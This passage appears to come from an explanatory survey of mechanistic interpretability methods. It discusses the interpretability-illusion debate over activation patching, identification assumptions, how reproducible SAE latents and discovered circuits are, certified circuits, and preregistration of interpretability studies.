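The direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ combines the disconnected and dormant units and leaves out the third. Suppose an experimenter patches along $v$ from the input 5, where $h = (5, 0, 5)$, into the input 1, where $h = (1, 0, 1)$. The two activations differ along $v$ only because of the first unit, but the patch divides that difference between the first two units. It adds $(2, 2, 0)$, which gives $h = (3, 2, 1)$ and an output of $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third unit would have given the same output, so someone who looked only at outputs would conclude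 that $v$ carries $x$ through the network.

MLP layers can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each layer's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues looked in the layer 8 MLP for a direction that represents which name comes first in an IOI sentence. They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. The layer 8 MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

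For comparison, they also trained a direction in the residual stream just after this layer, where the name movers do read the position of the names. The table gives the average share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average, and a negative value means the patch increased the difference.

| What they patched | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream |
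|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that can't affect the output by itself eliminated most of the direction's effect. Patching the whole layer didn't move the model towards the wrong name at all. The residual stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues found a more effective MLP direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the success of such a patch is weak evidence of what the layer has learned.

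In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They first apply the test to the toy network's third unit, the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ that Makelov and colleagues treat as correct. Removing the disconnected part of this direction leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along what remains from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8, only 20% of the intended change, so by this test the correct direction would be an illusion too.

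However, the 20% figure depends on using the shortened vector. The patching formula assumes a vector of length 1, and if the experimenter rescales $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ to that length, the output is the full 5. But the misleading direction then passes the test too. This network has a single output number, so only one direction in the hidden layer affects it, and removing the disconnected part from either candidate leaves that direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test tells good directions from bad ones.

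Wu and colleagues argue more generally that real features can overlap with disconnected directions, because inputs change the activations in many ways that later layers ignore. They see the result as a fact about the geometry of representations. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels in their toy example depend on the choice of axes, and that a suitable rotation would put the misleading direction in the place of the good one. In GPT-2, though, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether an explanation has to treat a model's components as separate.

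Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. Patching the MLP direction made GPT-2 switch to the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything relevant. In their own replication, patching a direction in the residual stream succeeded about 70% of the time. They point out that a patch can halve a small logit difference while lowering the probability of the right answer only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the MLP effect was still large for one component, since three such components could together change the answer.

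A second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is more open to criticism. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so each may do no more than produce one particular answer. This criticism doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, where they tested on new names and sentence templates. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the version of the original paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024.

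The two groups found much the same results for IOI but interpret them differently. A successful patch on one direction shows that the direction can change the answer. Makelov and colleagues' two further checks take little work, and in the MLP they gave good reason to doubt that the model uses the direction this way without the patch.

### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, describe the general problem with the phrase "validation is not identification". A validation measure such as faithfulness records what happened after an intervention. An *identification assumption* is a condition that must hold for the result to single out one causal explanation. They list three such assumptions for activation patching:

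- *Circuit completeness.* The components under study account for every causal pathway.
- *Pathway exclusivity.* Patching doesn't activate parallel pathways that are normally dormant.
- *Metric sufficiency.* The score reflects the property that the researcher wants to explain.

In the example with two redundant heads, the first assumption fails if a researcher finds only one of them. The MLP direction probably violates the second assumption, and the misranked circuits cast doubt on the third.

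Lin and Liu list four assumptions for SAEs. The latents must match the model's own features rather than being one of many possible ways to divide up its activations. Lin and Liu consider this assumption refuted by comparisons of SAEs of different sizes. Each latent must be impossible to break down into simpler ones and must stand for a single concept. Together, the latents must cover everything that affects the behaviour. Steering with a latent tests none of these assumptions, because a latent can change the output even if a different set of latents would describe the model equally well.

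Joshi and colleagues call explanations that are indistinguishable on the available evidence an *equivalence class*. A new kind of intervention may separate them, but more tests of the same kind won't, as Méloux and colleagues argued about parallel routes.

Lin and Liu propose that authors who make a causal claim should say so in the abstract and name the method that supports it. In the main text, those authors should list their assumptions, test or stress-test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Lin and Liu take the idea from econometrics, where researchers expect a paper about cause and effect to state its assumptions, whichever statistical framework it uses.

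To show that interpretability papers rarely do this, they audited ten selected from different areas of the field. One person assessed all ten. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a validation measure as causal support without separating the two, and three more did so partly. The other two kept them separate, and both were about how such measures fail.

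Lin and Liu's verdicts are sometimes stricter than the papers deserve. They write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the concern about parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues' completeness test did check for missing parallel pathways, though not for the more specific risk that patching might activate a dormant one. An audit that looks for explicit statements will underrate a paper that tests an assumption without naming it.

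The larger audit covered 30 papers. Two coders worked independently, using only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. They recorded no dedicated section on assumptions in any paper, but an abstract wouldn't normally show whether a paper has one. Lin and Liu consider this count of zero their most robust finding, although reading the full texts could change it. They counted 19 or 26 papers that used a validation measure in place of an assumption, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the coders.

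Those disagreements were frequent on some questions. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.56 for the type of claim in the abstract, 0.43 for the use of validation measures as causal support, and 0.26 for whether the paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu interpret the 0.26 as a sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly. It could equally mean that the coding rules were vague or that abstracts contain too little information to decide. The audits make it plausible that papers rarely state their assumptions explicitly, but the audits can't show how often researchers leave those assumptions untested.

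### How much to ask of exploratory work

Researchers exploring an unfamiliar behaviour often can't say which assumptions matter, let alone test them. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching from confirmatory patching. In exploratory patching, researchers usually patch one component at a time and use prompts that differ in a single respect. In confirmatory patching, they replace everything outside the proposed circuit, using prompts that vary every part of the explanation, and check that the behaviour survives. A false lead from exploratory patching means running a few more experiments, whereas requiring researchers to identify a result's cause before reporting it would suppress useful leads.

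Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, agree that a new field benefits from starting without fixed rules. They think interpretability now has enough experience for some standards, but they want minimal guidelines that the community can revise and warn against treating any checklist as proof of quality. Supporters of *pragmatic interpretability* judge a method by whether it improves some measurable outcome, not by whether it explains the model. If steering reliably makes a model refuse harmful requests, an engineer may not need to know whether another explanation fits the data. Joshi and colleagues reply that causal analysis helps predict when such a success will carry over to new conditions.

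Lin and Liu's proposal requires authors to disclose their assumptions but not to prove them, so it is less demanding than the objection suggests. It also applies only to causal claims. "Ablating these five heads lowered the logit difference on these prompts" describes an experimental result, which is enough to propose a candidate mechanism. "These five heads compute the answer" rules out other explanations, so it needs more support. Lin and Liu acknowledge that lists of assumptions could become a formality, and they want reviewers to look for real tests.

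No finite set of interventions can rule out every alternative, so requiring researchers to identify a single explanation would be too strict, even for a confirmed mechanism. A more reasonable standard is that they name the most likely alternatives, such as a backup head or a dormant pathway, and run an experiment that could reveal them. If they can't, they can narrow the claim.

Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that used different methods and reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. Both seemed credible. A third study later found that each was partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. Stating the assumptions might have revealed the incompatibility sooner, though it wouldn't have settled which account was correct.

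## Repeated extraction and transfer between conditions

If a method has found a mechanism in a model, repeating the analysis should find it again. Researchers test this by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the random starting weights of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or the prompts in a dataset, and comparing the results. If the results differ, they have to work out whether the model has two mechanisms or the results describe one mechanism in two ways.

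### The same SAE trained twice

A number called the *seed* determines an SAE's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and received the same data in the same order, so only their seeds differed.

Because the latents of an SAE come in no particular order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with its own partner in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. Accidental matches would fall far below that threshold, because the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others in this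 768-dimensional space typically has a cosine of about 0.15.

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same Pythia layer shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents look meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its automatic explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, although the latent's similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Shared latents were easier to explain on average, but a latent's absence from one SAE is poor evidence that the model lacks the feature.

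The overlap grew with longer training and shrank when the SAEs had more latents or more of them active at once. TopK SAEs agreed less across seeds than ReLU SAEs trained with the standard penalty. TopK SAEs recovered the most planted features in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues, but those tests didn't include standard ReLU SAEs. These results therefore don't show whether the more stable type is also more accurate.

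A shared seed can also make separate SAEs look more alike than they should. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope. Another study had used those SAEs to match latents between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think its good results probably depended on the shared seed.

Part of the disagreement may come from comparing latents one at a time. If a model represents something with a plane of activations instead of a single direction, one SAE could cover the plane with three latents pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another could use 60°, 180° and 300°. Each set can reconstruct any point in the plane with at most two active latents. But the closest match between the sets has a cosine of 0.5, so under the 0.7 rule the two SAEs share no latents.

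Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that SAEs trained on a synthetic model recovered the right subspace but divided it into different latents with each seed. They also estimated how likely each latent in a range of real SAEs was to have a similar latent in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

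These results suggest that researchers could make SAE findings more reproducible by relying on latents that recur across several seeds, or by treating a group of latents that spans the same subspace as one unit. Another approach is to change the training. Paulo and Belrose cite work from 2024 that improved TopK SAEs by training two with different seeds and forcing them to align. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an SAE's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that its features are reproducible, so good performance can't replace checking for reproducibility directly.

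### What a larger SAE finds

Researchers also have to choose how many latents an SAE has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the 768-latent SAE. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one.

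Leask and colleagues tested whether the unmatched latents carried new information by adding individual latents from the larger SAE to the smaller one, which they call *stitching*. Adding latents without a close match tended to lower the reconstruction error, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. The error tended to rise when the added latents had a close match, because the combined SAE then counted the same information twice.

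A larger SAE may also combine concepts that a smaller one keeps apart. Suppose every input shows one of three shapes in one of three colours. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each shape and colour, with two active at a time. An SAE with room for nine can have a latent for every combination, such as "blue square", so only one is active per input. The sparsity penalty favours this, even though the nine latents contain no information that the six lacked.

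Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations with a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. They used 2,304 meta-latents to rebuild the directions of 49,152 ordinary latents, with about four meta-latents active for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

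The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdowns are incomplete. They also don't show that GPT-2 computes "Einstein" from those parts, since a model could use a direction as a single unit even if the direction can be written as a sum. But the results are evidence against the idea that a large enough SAE would find a complete set of indivisible features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

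### Circuits from resampled prompts

Circuit searches usually average each edge's effect over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much those effects vary. In GPT-2 small, where they calculated the exact effect of patching each edge, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the average. With EAP, a faster gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

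Averaging over more prompts reduces this noise, so edges with large effects should survive, but edges near the cut-off may not. If two edges have true average effects of 0.50 and 0.48, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, a new sample of prompts will put them in the wrong order about 39% of the time. When that happens, a search that keeps only one of them will return a different circuit.

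Méloux and colleagues tested how often this happens with EAP-IG, the version of EAP that averages gradients at several points between the original input and the altered one. They ran it on IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits with the *Jaccard index*,

$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|},$$

the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

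Circuits extracted from 100 new datasets, each drawn with replacement from the original prompts, had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Two circuits of 100 edges with that index share about 72 edges. Fresh datasets from the same prompt generator gave a higher index, 0.79. Resampling may exaggerate how much the circuits vary, because each resampled dataset repeats some prompts and contains only about 63% of the originals.

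Changing the search settings had a larger effect. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG with different averaging and patching methods found circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so neither was clearly better. For IOI in the same model, every setting gave a circuit of at most 12 edges that disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Low overlap between those circuits is less informative because none of them reproduced the behaviour.

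Méloux and colleagues distinguish this kind of instability, which better estimates or more data may remove, from cases where no single explanation can be identified even with more data. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets.

Bayat Makou and colleagues describe earlier work by Méloux and other colleagues, who listed every valid explanation of small networks trained on Boolean functions and found several circuits that reproduced the same network without error, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network under intervention. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

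### Different circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether the same thing happens in trained language models, and how a researcher could tell whether two descriptions refer to two mechanisms or to one. They kept the task the same but changed how common its words were. Each prompt contains a sequence of five tokens followed by a target token, then ten unrelated tokens, then the five-token sequence again. The model must then repeat the target. In a shortened version, "A B C D … A B C" should continue with "D".

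Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They divided tokens into four bands by their frequency in the models' training text. All the tokens were lowercase words, and every band had the same distribution of word lengths. Each band was one condition, and a fifth, the control, drew tokens from all four bands in proportion to frequency. They ran ACDC on three independent samples of prompts for each model and condition, which produced 75 circuits.

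All 75 circuits did better than random circuits of the same size, and removing a circuit reduced the model's accuracy to almost zero. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. The table also shows how accurate the circuits were on their own band and on others, and how much accuracy a circuit kept when it was reduced to the edges present in all five conditions. Bayat Makou and colleagues call these edges the *universal core*.

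| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands | Accuracy kept by universal core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% | 71% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% | 67% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% | 53% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% | 45% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% | 14% |

The overlap figures could suggest that the larger models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. The differences between bands are small but statistically reliable. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words also have more edges, and the universal core contributes less as the models grow.

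However, a circuit found on one band is almost as accurate on the others, even when more than half of the edges differ between the bands' circuits. The circuits look specialised, but tests show no corresponding difference in what they compute, a mismatch that Bayat Makou and colleagues call *phantom specialization*.

Repeating the search within one band also produced circuits with largely different edges but similar function. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Yet when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on the prompts from another sample, its accuracy was 99–102% of its accuracy on the prompts from its own sample.

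### Do the differing edges do different work?

To test the edges outside the universal core, Bayat Makou and colleagues added them back and measured the gain in accuracy. If $\Delta_b$ is the gain on the band $b$ that the edges came from, and $\Delta_{b\to b'}$ is the gain on another condition $b'$, the *transfer efficiency* is

$$\text{TE}(b) = \frac{\text{average of } \Delta_{b\to b'} \text{ over the other conditions}}{\Delta_b}.$$

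A transfer efficiency of 1 means the edges help as much on other bands as on the one where the search found them, and a value near 0 means they help only on that band. In the 1.4B model, the edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and by 73.3 points elsewhere, for a transfer efficiency of 97%. The lowest value was 81%, in the smallest model, which did the task badly to begin with.

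Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as unique to one condition. But the gains equal the whole difference between the universal core and the full circuit, which suggests that the test restored every edge outside the core, including those found in two, three or four conditions. If so, the high transfer efficiency is weak evidence about the edges unique to one band, because widely shared edges could produce it.

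Their test of a larger shared core avoids this problem. When they kept the edges found in at least three of the five conditions, these circuits closed at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the full circuit in every model above 70M parameters, so edges found in only one or two conditions were almost unnecessary. The universal core also contained a disproportionate share of the previous-token and induction heads that earlier research had linked to copying. The circuits differed mostly in how the search completed them around these heads.

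A likely reason is redundancy. ACDC removes edges one at a time, and each removal changes the measured importance of those that remain. If two routes can do the same job, a slight difference between prompts can decide which one ACDC removes first. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the search samples from a set of equally good circuits. Their evidence can't show whether the model uses several routes at once or the search merely has several ways to choose a small working circuit. Researchers would have to ablate several of the alternative circuits together to find out.

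A small advantage for the original band remained, at 1.6 to 2.9 points, and was statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to their ablation method, because it disappeared when they used zeros instead of values from other prompts. But with zeros, the circuits in the three largest models hardly worked at all, which weakens their argument. With averages, the advantage was no longer significant, but it was larger in those three models, at about 5 to 7 points, so a slight specialisation is still possible.

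Transfer was also uneven. In the 1.4B model, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, while circuits found on the two more common bands scored only 72% on rare words. The circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others, which may be enough to explain the difference. The difference could also mean that rare words need processing that a circuit for common words leaves out.

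Bayat Makou and colleagues also used activation patching to swap the final token's activation between bands. In the four larger models, the output switched to the target of the prompt that supplied the activation at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band worked no better. But in most of the models, the swap worked best at a layer close to the end, where the activation may already contain the finished answer. The swaps therefore show that the bands represent the answer in compatible ways, but are weaker evidence that the models compute it in the same way.

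Frequency did affect when the full models settled on their final prediction. They did so after 78–90% of the layers for rare words, compared with 61–72% for common ones. The circuits reproduced this delay. Two conditions can therefore use interchangeable circuits and still differ in how processing unfolds across the layers.

Only the separation between structure and function carried over to a second task, in which the models had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject despite a misleading noun in between. Transfer efficiency was 94–99% across the three bands with matched word lengths, and the edges found in most conditions again gave nearly all of the accuracy. But circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models the uneven transfer went in the opposite direction.

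### Keeping an edge or everything its source sends

These comparisons depend on what "keeping" a circuit means. Suppose that head A sends information to heads B and C, and the search selects only the edge from A to B. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps that edge and replaces what A sends to C with a value from another prompt. *Source-level* evaluation keeps everything that A sends, because A is the source of at least one selected edge. This includes what A sends to C, which isn't part of the proposed circuit.

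In the 1.4B model, the universal core (the edges present in all five conditions) had an accuracy of about 12% at the edge level and 97% at the source level, a gap of 85 points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model. The model needs edges beyond the core, but different sets of them will work. A researcher who used only source-level evaluation would have missed this and concluded that the core was nearly enough on its own.

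Many circuit studies make claims only about which heads matter, and source-level evaluation may be adequate for those claims. But when researchers make claims about which connections carry the information, source-level evaluation tests a much larger circuit than the one they propose.

### A task with two real mechanisms

The failure to find specialised mechanisms would mean little if the tests could not detect them, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task that needs two. A token at the start of each prompt, the *cue*, determines which rule the model must follow. Under one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came after it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt's content and answer from a table it memorised during training.

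The researchers trained ten small transformers, seven of which learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, they ablated parts of each network to check that the two rules used different components. In six of the seven, ablating the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLPs in those layers did the reverse.

They then applied the same circuit search and transfer tests to these six networks. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly between samples. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21 and a transfer efficiency of −0.06, so the edges that one rule needed did not help with the other. The pipeline gave the right answer in all six networks.

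This makes the result on word frequency more convincing, because a complete split between mechanisms would have shown up. However, the control is an easy case because its two rules use almost entirely separate parts of a tiny network, whereas a real model might handle rare words with a small adjustment to a shared mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that an advantage had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They also didn't test for specialisation at particular token positions or among features within one component.

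### Guaranteeing a stable circuit

If repeated searches find some edges only some of the time, one response is to keep only the edges they find consistently. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) do this with a mathematical guarantee in *Certified Circuits*. They make 1,000 reduced copies of the dataset, deleting each example from each copy with probability $p$, and run an existing discovery algorithm on every copy. A component goes into the circuit if the algorithm selects it with a probability above a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.95. It stays out if the algorithm rejects it that often, or if neither probability passes the threshold and the method abstains.

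The guarantee covers up to $r$ edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

To see why it works, suppose $p$ is 0.6 and someone replaces one example. The replaced example is missing from 60% of the reduced copies, so those copies are the same for both datasets. Only the other 40% can change. A component selected in more than 95% of the old copies must therefore be selected in more than 55% of the new ones, which is still a majority. In general, $r$ edits can lower the selection rate by at most $1 - p^r$, and the formula gives the largest $r$ that preserves the majority. With these settings, $r$ is 1. Because the selection rates are estimated from 1,000 copies, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

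Anani and colleagues state that the decision about each component stays the same after such edits. However, the arithmetic guarantees this only for the majority vote. If a component's selection rate fell to 60%, it would keep its majority, but a new run with the 95% threshold would abstain.

The method was tested on three image models (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16) and one language model, GPT-2 small. The certified circuits were as accurate as ordinary EAP-IG circuits but had 58% fewer edges on IOI, 38% fewer on a harder version of IOI and 75% fewer on greater-than. Many edges in the ordinary circuits were therefore unnecessary for the answers. Whether the method works as well for larger language models is unknown.

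### Stable results that are still wrong

A stability guarantee applies to the discovery algorithm, not to the model's mechanism. If the algorithm makes the same mistake on every copy of the data, all the votes will agree on that mistake. Training a cross-layer transcoder repeatedly might likewise produce the same shortcut every time, since the training rewards it.

The certified image circuits of Anani and colleagues may be useful, but their high accuracy is not evidence of faithfulness. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 model classified only 7% correctly, while the circuits scored 94%. A circuit that described how the model handles those photographs would have reproduced most of its mistakes. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit for crocodiles could score well by favouring the answer "crocodile".

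A circuit can also be stable because it contains parts that the model needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) searched for a separate circuit on each of 1,000 examples of a task, for six tasks and five models. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. When the components were whole attention heads and MLP layers, the results looked very consistent, with a median of 89% of each example's EAP-IG circuit belonging to the task's circuit.

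But the circuits were not specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 points more than ablating a different task's circuit. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers. When Li and Subramani used individual MLP neurons instead, the circuits were more specific to their tasks but less stable across examples. Ablating a task's own circuit did far more damage than ablating another's, but a median of only 4% of each example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit.

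Li and Subramani also compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, another attribution method. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Repeated searches with one method can therefore give similar circuits more because of the method than because of the task.

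## Predictions on fresh data and independent re-examination

Repeating a search can reproduce its mistakes, so a candidate mechanism also needs a test that the search could not have influenced. Researchers can derive a falsifiable prediction from the mechanism and choose the analysis method before checking the prediction on prompts or models that the search did not use.

### One latent and three sets of prompts

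The researcher who searched 73,728 latents for sarcasm suspects that one of them makes the model answer "yes" when asked whether a review is sarcastic. She could collect 600 reviews, half of them sarcastic, and split them at random into three sets of 200 before looking at any activations.

| Set | What she does | What she can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Ranks all the latents by how well they separate the two kinds of review, and keeps the best 20 | Everything |
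| Selection | Compares the 20, picks one, and settles its threshold and the method of ablation | The latent, the threshold and the method |
| Test | Runs the finished analysis once | Nothing |

A researcher who picks the most accurate of 20 latents on a set of reviews can't use the same reviews to test it. Suppose each latent really classifies 60% of reviews correctly. With 200 reviews, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will typically score 66% or 67%. On new reviews, it will score around 60%.

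Before opening the test set, she writes down her predictions. For example, ablating the latent should lower the logit difference between "yes" and "no" by at least 0.5 on sarcastic reviews and by less than 0.1 on sincere ones. The drop on sarcastic reviews should also be larger than for 95 of 100 random latents that are about equally active. If the logit difference falls by 0.2 on both kinds of review, the prediction has failed, even if she can think of a good reason afterwards. She can revise the hypothesis, but she then needs new reviews to test it, because the test set has become another selection set.

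If all 600 reviews came from one website, a successful prediction is unlikely to be luck, but the latent might still be responding to punctuation common on that site. Researchers could check for this with reviews from other sites, and could test whether the mechanism is more general by looking for it in other models.

Researchers are also tempted to stop collecting data as soon as the result looks good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers confidence bounds that stay valid no matter how often researchers check their results. The method repeatedly samples an input and an intervention, computes a bounded score, and estimates the population average. On small image networks and IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, it could certify some claims of high fidelity. It also showed that the data didn't support some differences between methods, and that some results depended on which interventions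 were sampled.

### Predict, intervene, validate

Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, combines such tests into a pipeline called Predict–Intervene–Validate. Bugaud demonstrated it on Elman networks, not on transformers. An Elman network is a simple recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds its hidden state into the next step. The mechanism tested involves hidden-state dimensions that stay the same whatever the input.

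- *Predict.* The researcher registers a measurement that should reveal which networks behave as the mechanism implies, and only then generates the test data. On 300 fresh networks, Bugaud's predictions had an AUC of 0.97. At the threshold registered in advance, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they covered 92.0% of the positive cases.
- *Intervene.* The researcher edits weights or holds activations fixed, with controls for other explanations. Bugaud's edits to the weights broke the proposed mechanism in all 393 cases.
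- *Validate.* The researcher applies the claim under new conditions without adjusting any settings. It held in all 160 cases when Bugaud scaled the problem up by a factor of 12.5. If those cases were independent, a true failure rate of 2% would have produced a perfect result less than 4% of the time.

Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed the thresholds that Bugaud had registered in advance. Peng and colleagues defended SAEs as discovery tools without reporting a comparable failure rate. Bugaud's rate can't be applied to language models, though, and a hypothesis that fails a strict threshold may still be partly right.

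The pipeline suits claims about a population of networks. Researchers can train hundreds of small recurrent networks, but Claude 3.5 Haiku is a single model, so they need fresh prompts to test a claim about it. If they test it on other language models instead, a failure could mean either that the original claim is wrong or that the other models work differently.

### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, methods and planned analysis in a time-stamped document before running a study. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) argued for it in natural language processing (NLP), where they found only four earlier papers that mentioned it. They argue that researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data make many small decisions that favour one result, often without noticing. Their preregistration form covers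 the hypothesis, outcome measure, parameter settings, division of the data and statistical analysis. A circuit study could add the ablation method and the score at which the circuit counts as having failed.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues also recommend *registered reports*, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. Negative results would have the same chance of being published as positive ones. They accept that many good hypotheses come from looking at data, but they recommend treating such work as exploratory and then registering a follow-up on a new test set.

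Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, objects that the line between exploratory and confirmatory analysis is unclear. Suppose a researcher ablates a head, sees that the model gets worse at continuing repeated sequences, and then recalls earlier work on induction heads. Her test is exploratory because she didn't plan it. But the hypothesis was published before her experiment and wasn't based on her result, so the result can support it as well as if she had planned the test. Rubin's criterion is whether the current result was used to form the hypothesis, which a registration date can't settle.

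Rubin argues that readers can judge a finding without knowing the original plan if researchers explain their choices, publish their data and code, and show how the result changes under other reasonable analyses. This standard works well for open models, where anyone can repeat an ablation, but less well for proprietary ones. Published code also won't include prompt sets that a researcher tried and deleted. With a registration, readers can at least check whether the reported prompts were the planned ones.

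*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) discusses the objection that researchers could explore an existing dataset, register only the hypothesis that worked, and then "test" it on the same data. Registering before data collection would rarely be possible, because few NLP papers introduce new datasets. Interpretability researchers are better placed, because they can often generate new prompts easily after registering. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) suggests that a pilot study could also predict how much testing a claim about mechanism will need, so that researchers could register that amount too, as in clinical trials.

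### Does planning appear in open models?

The rhyme-planning account of Claude 3.5 Haiku is a useful case for re-examination because several groups have followed it up, although the model and its transcoder are private. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They required evidence of two things:

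- *Forward planning:* an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word.
- *Backward planning:* the same representation makes the model write earlier words that prepare for it.

The main task used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" if the model is going to output "accountant". The 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest models always chose "a", and the 4B and 8B models fell in between.

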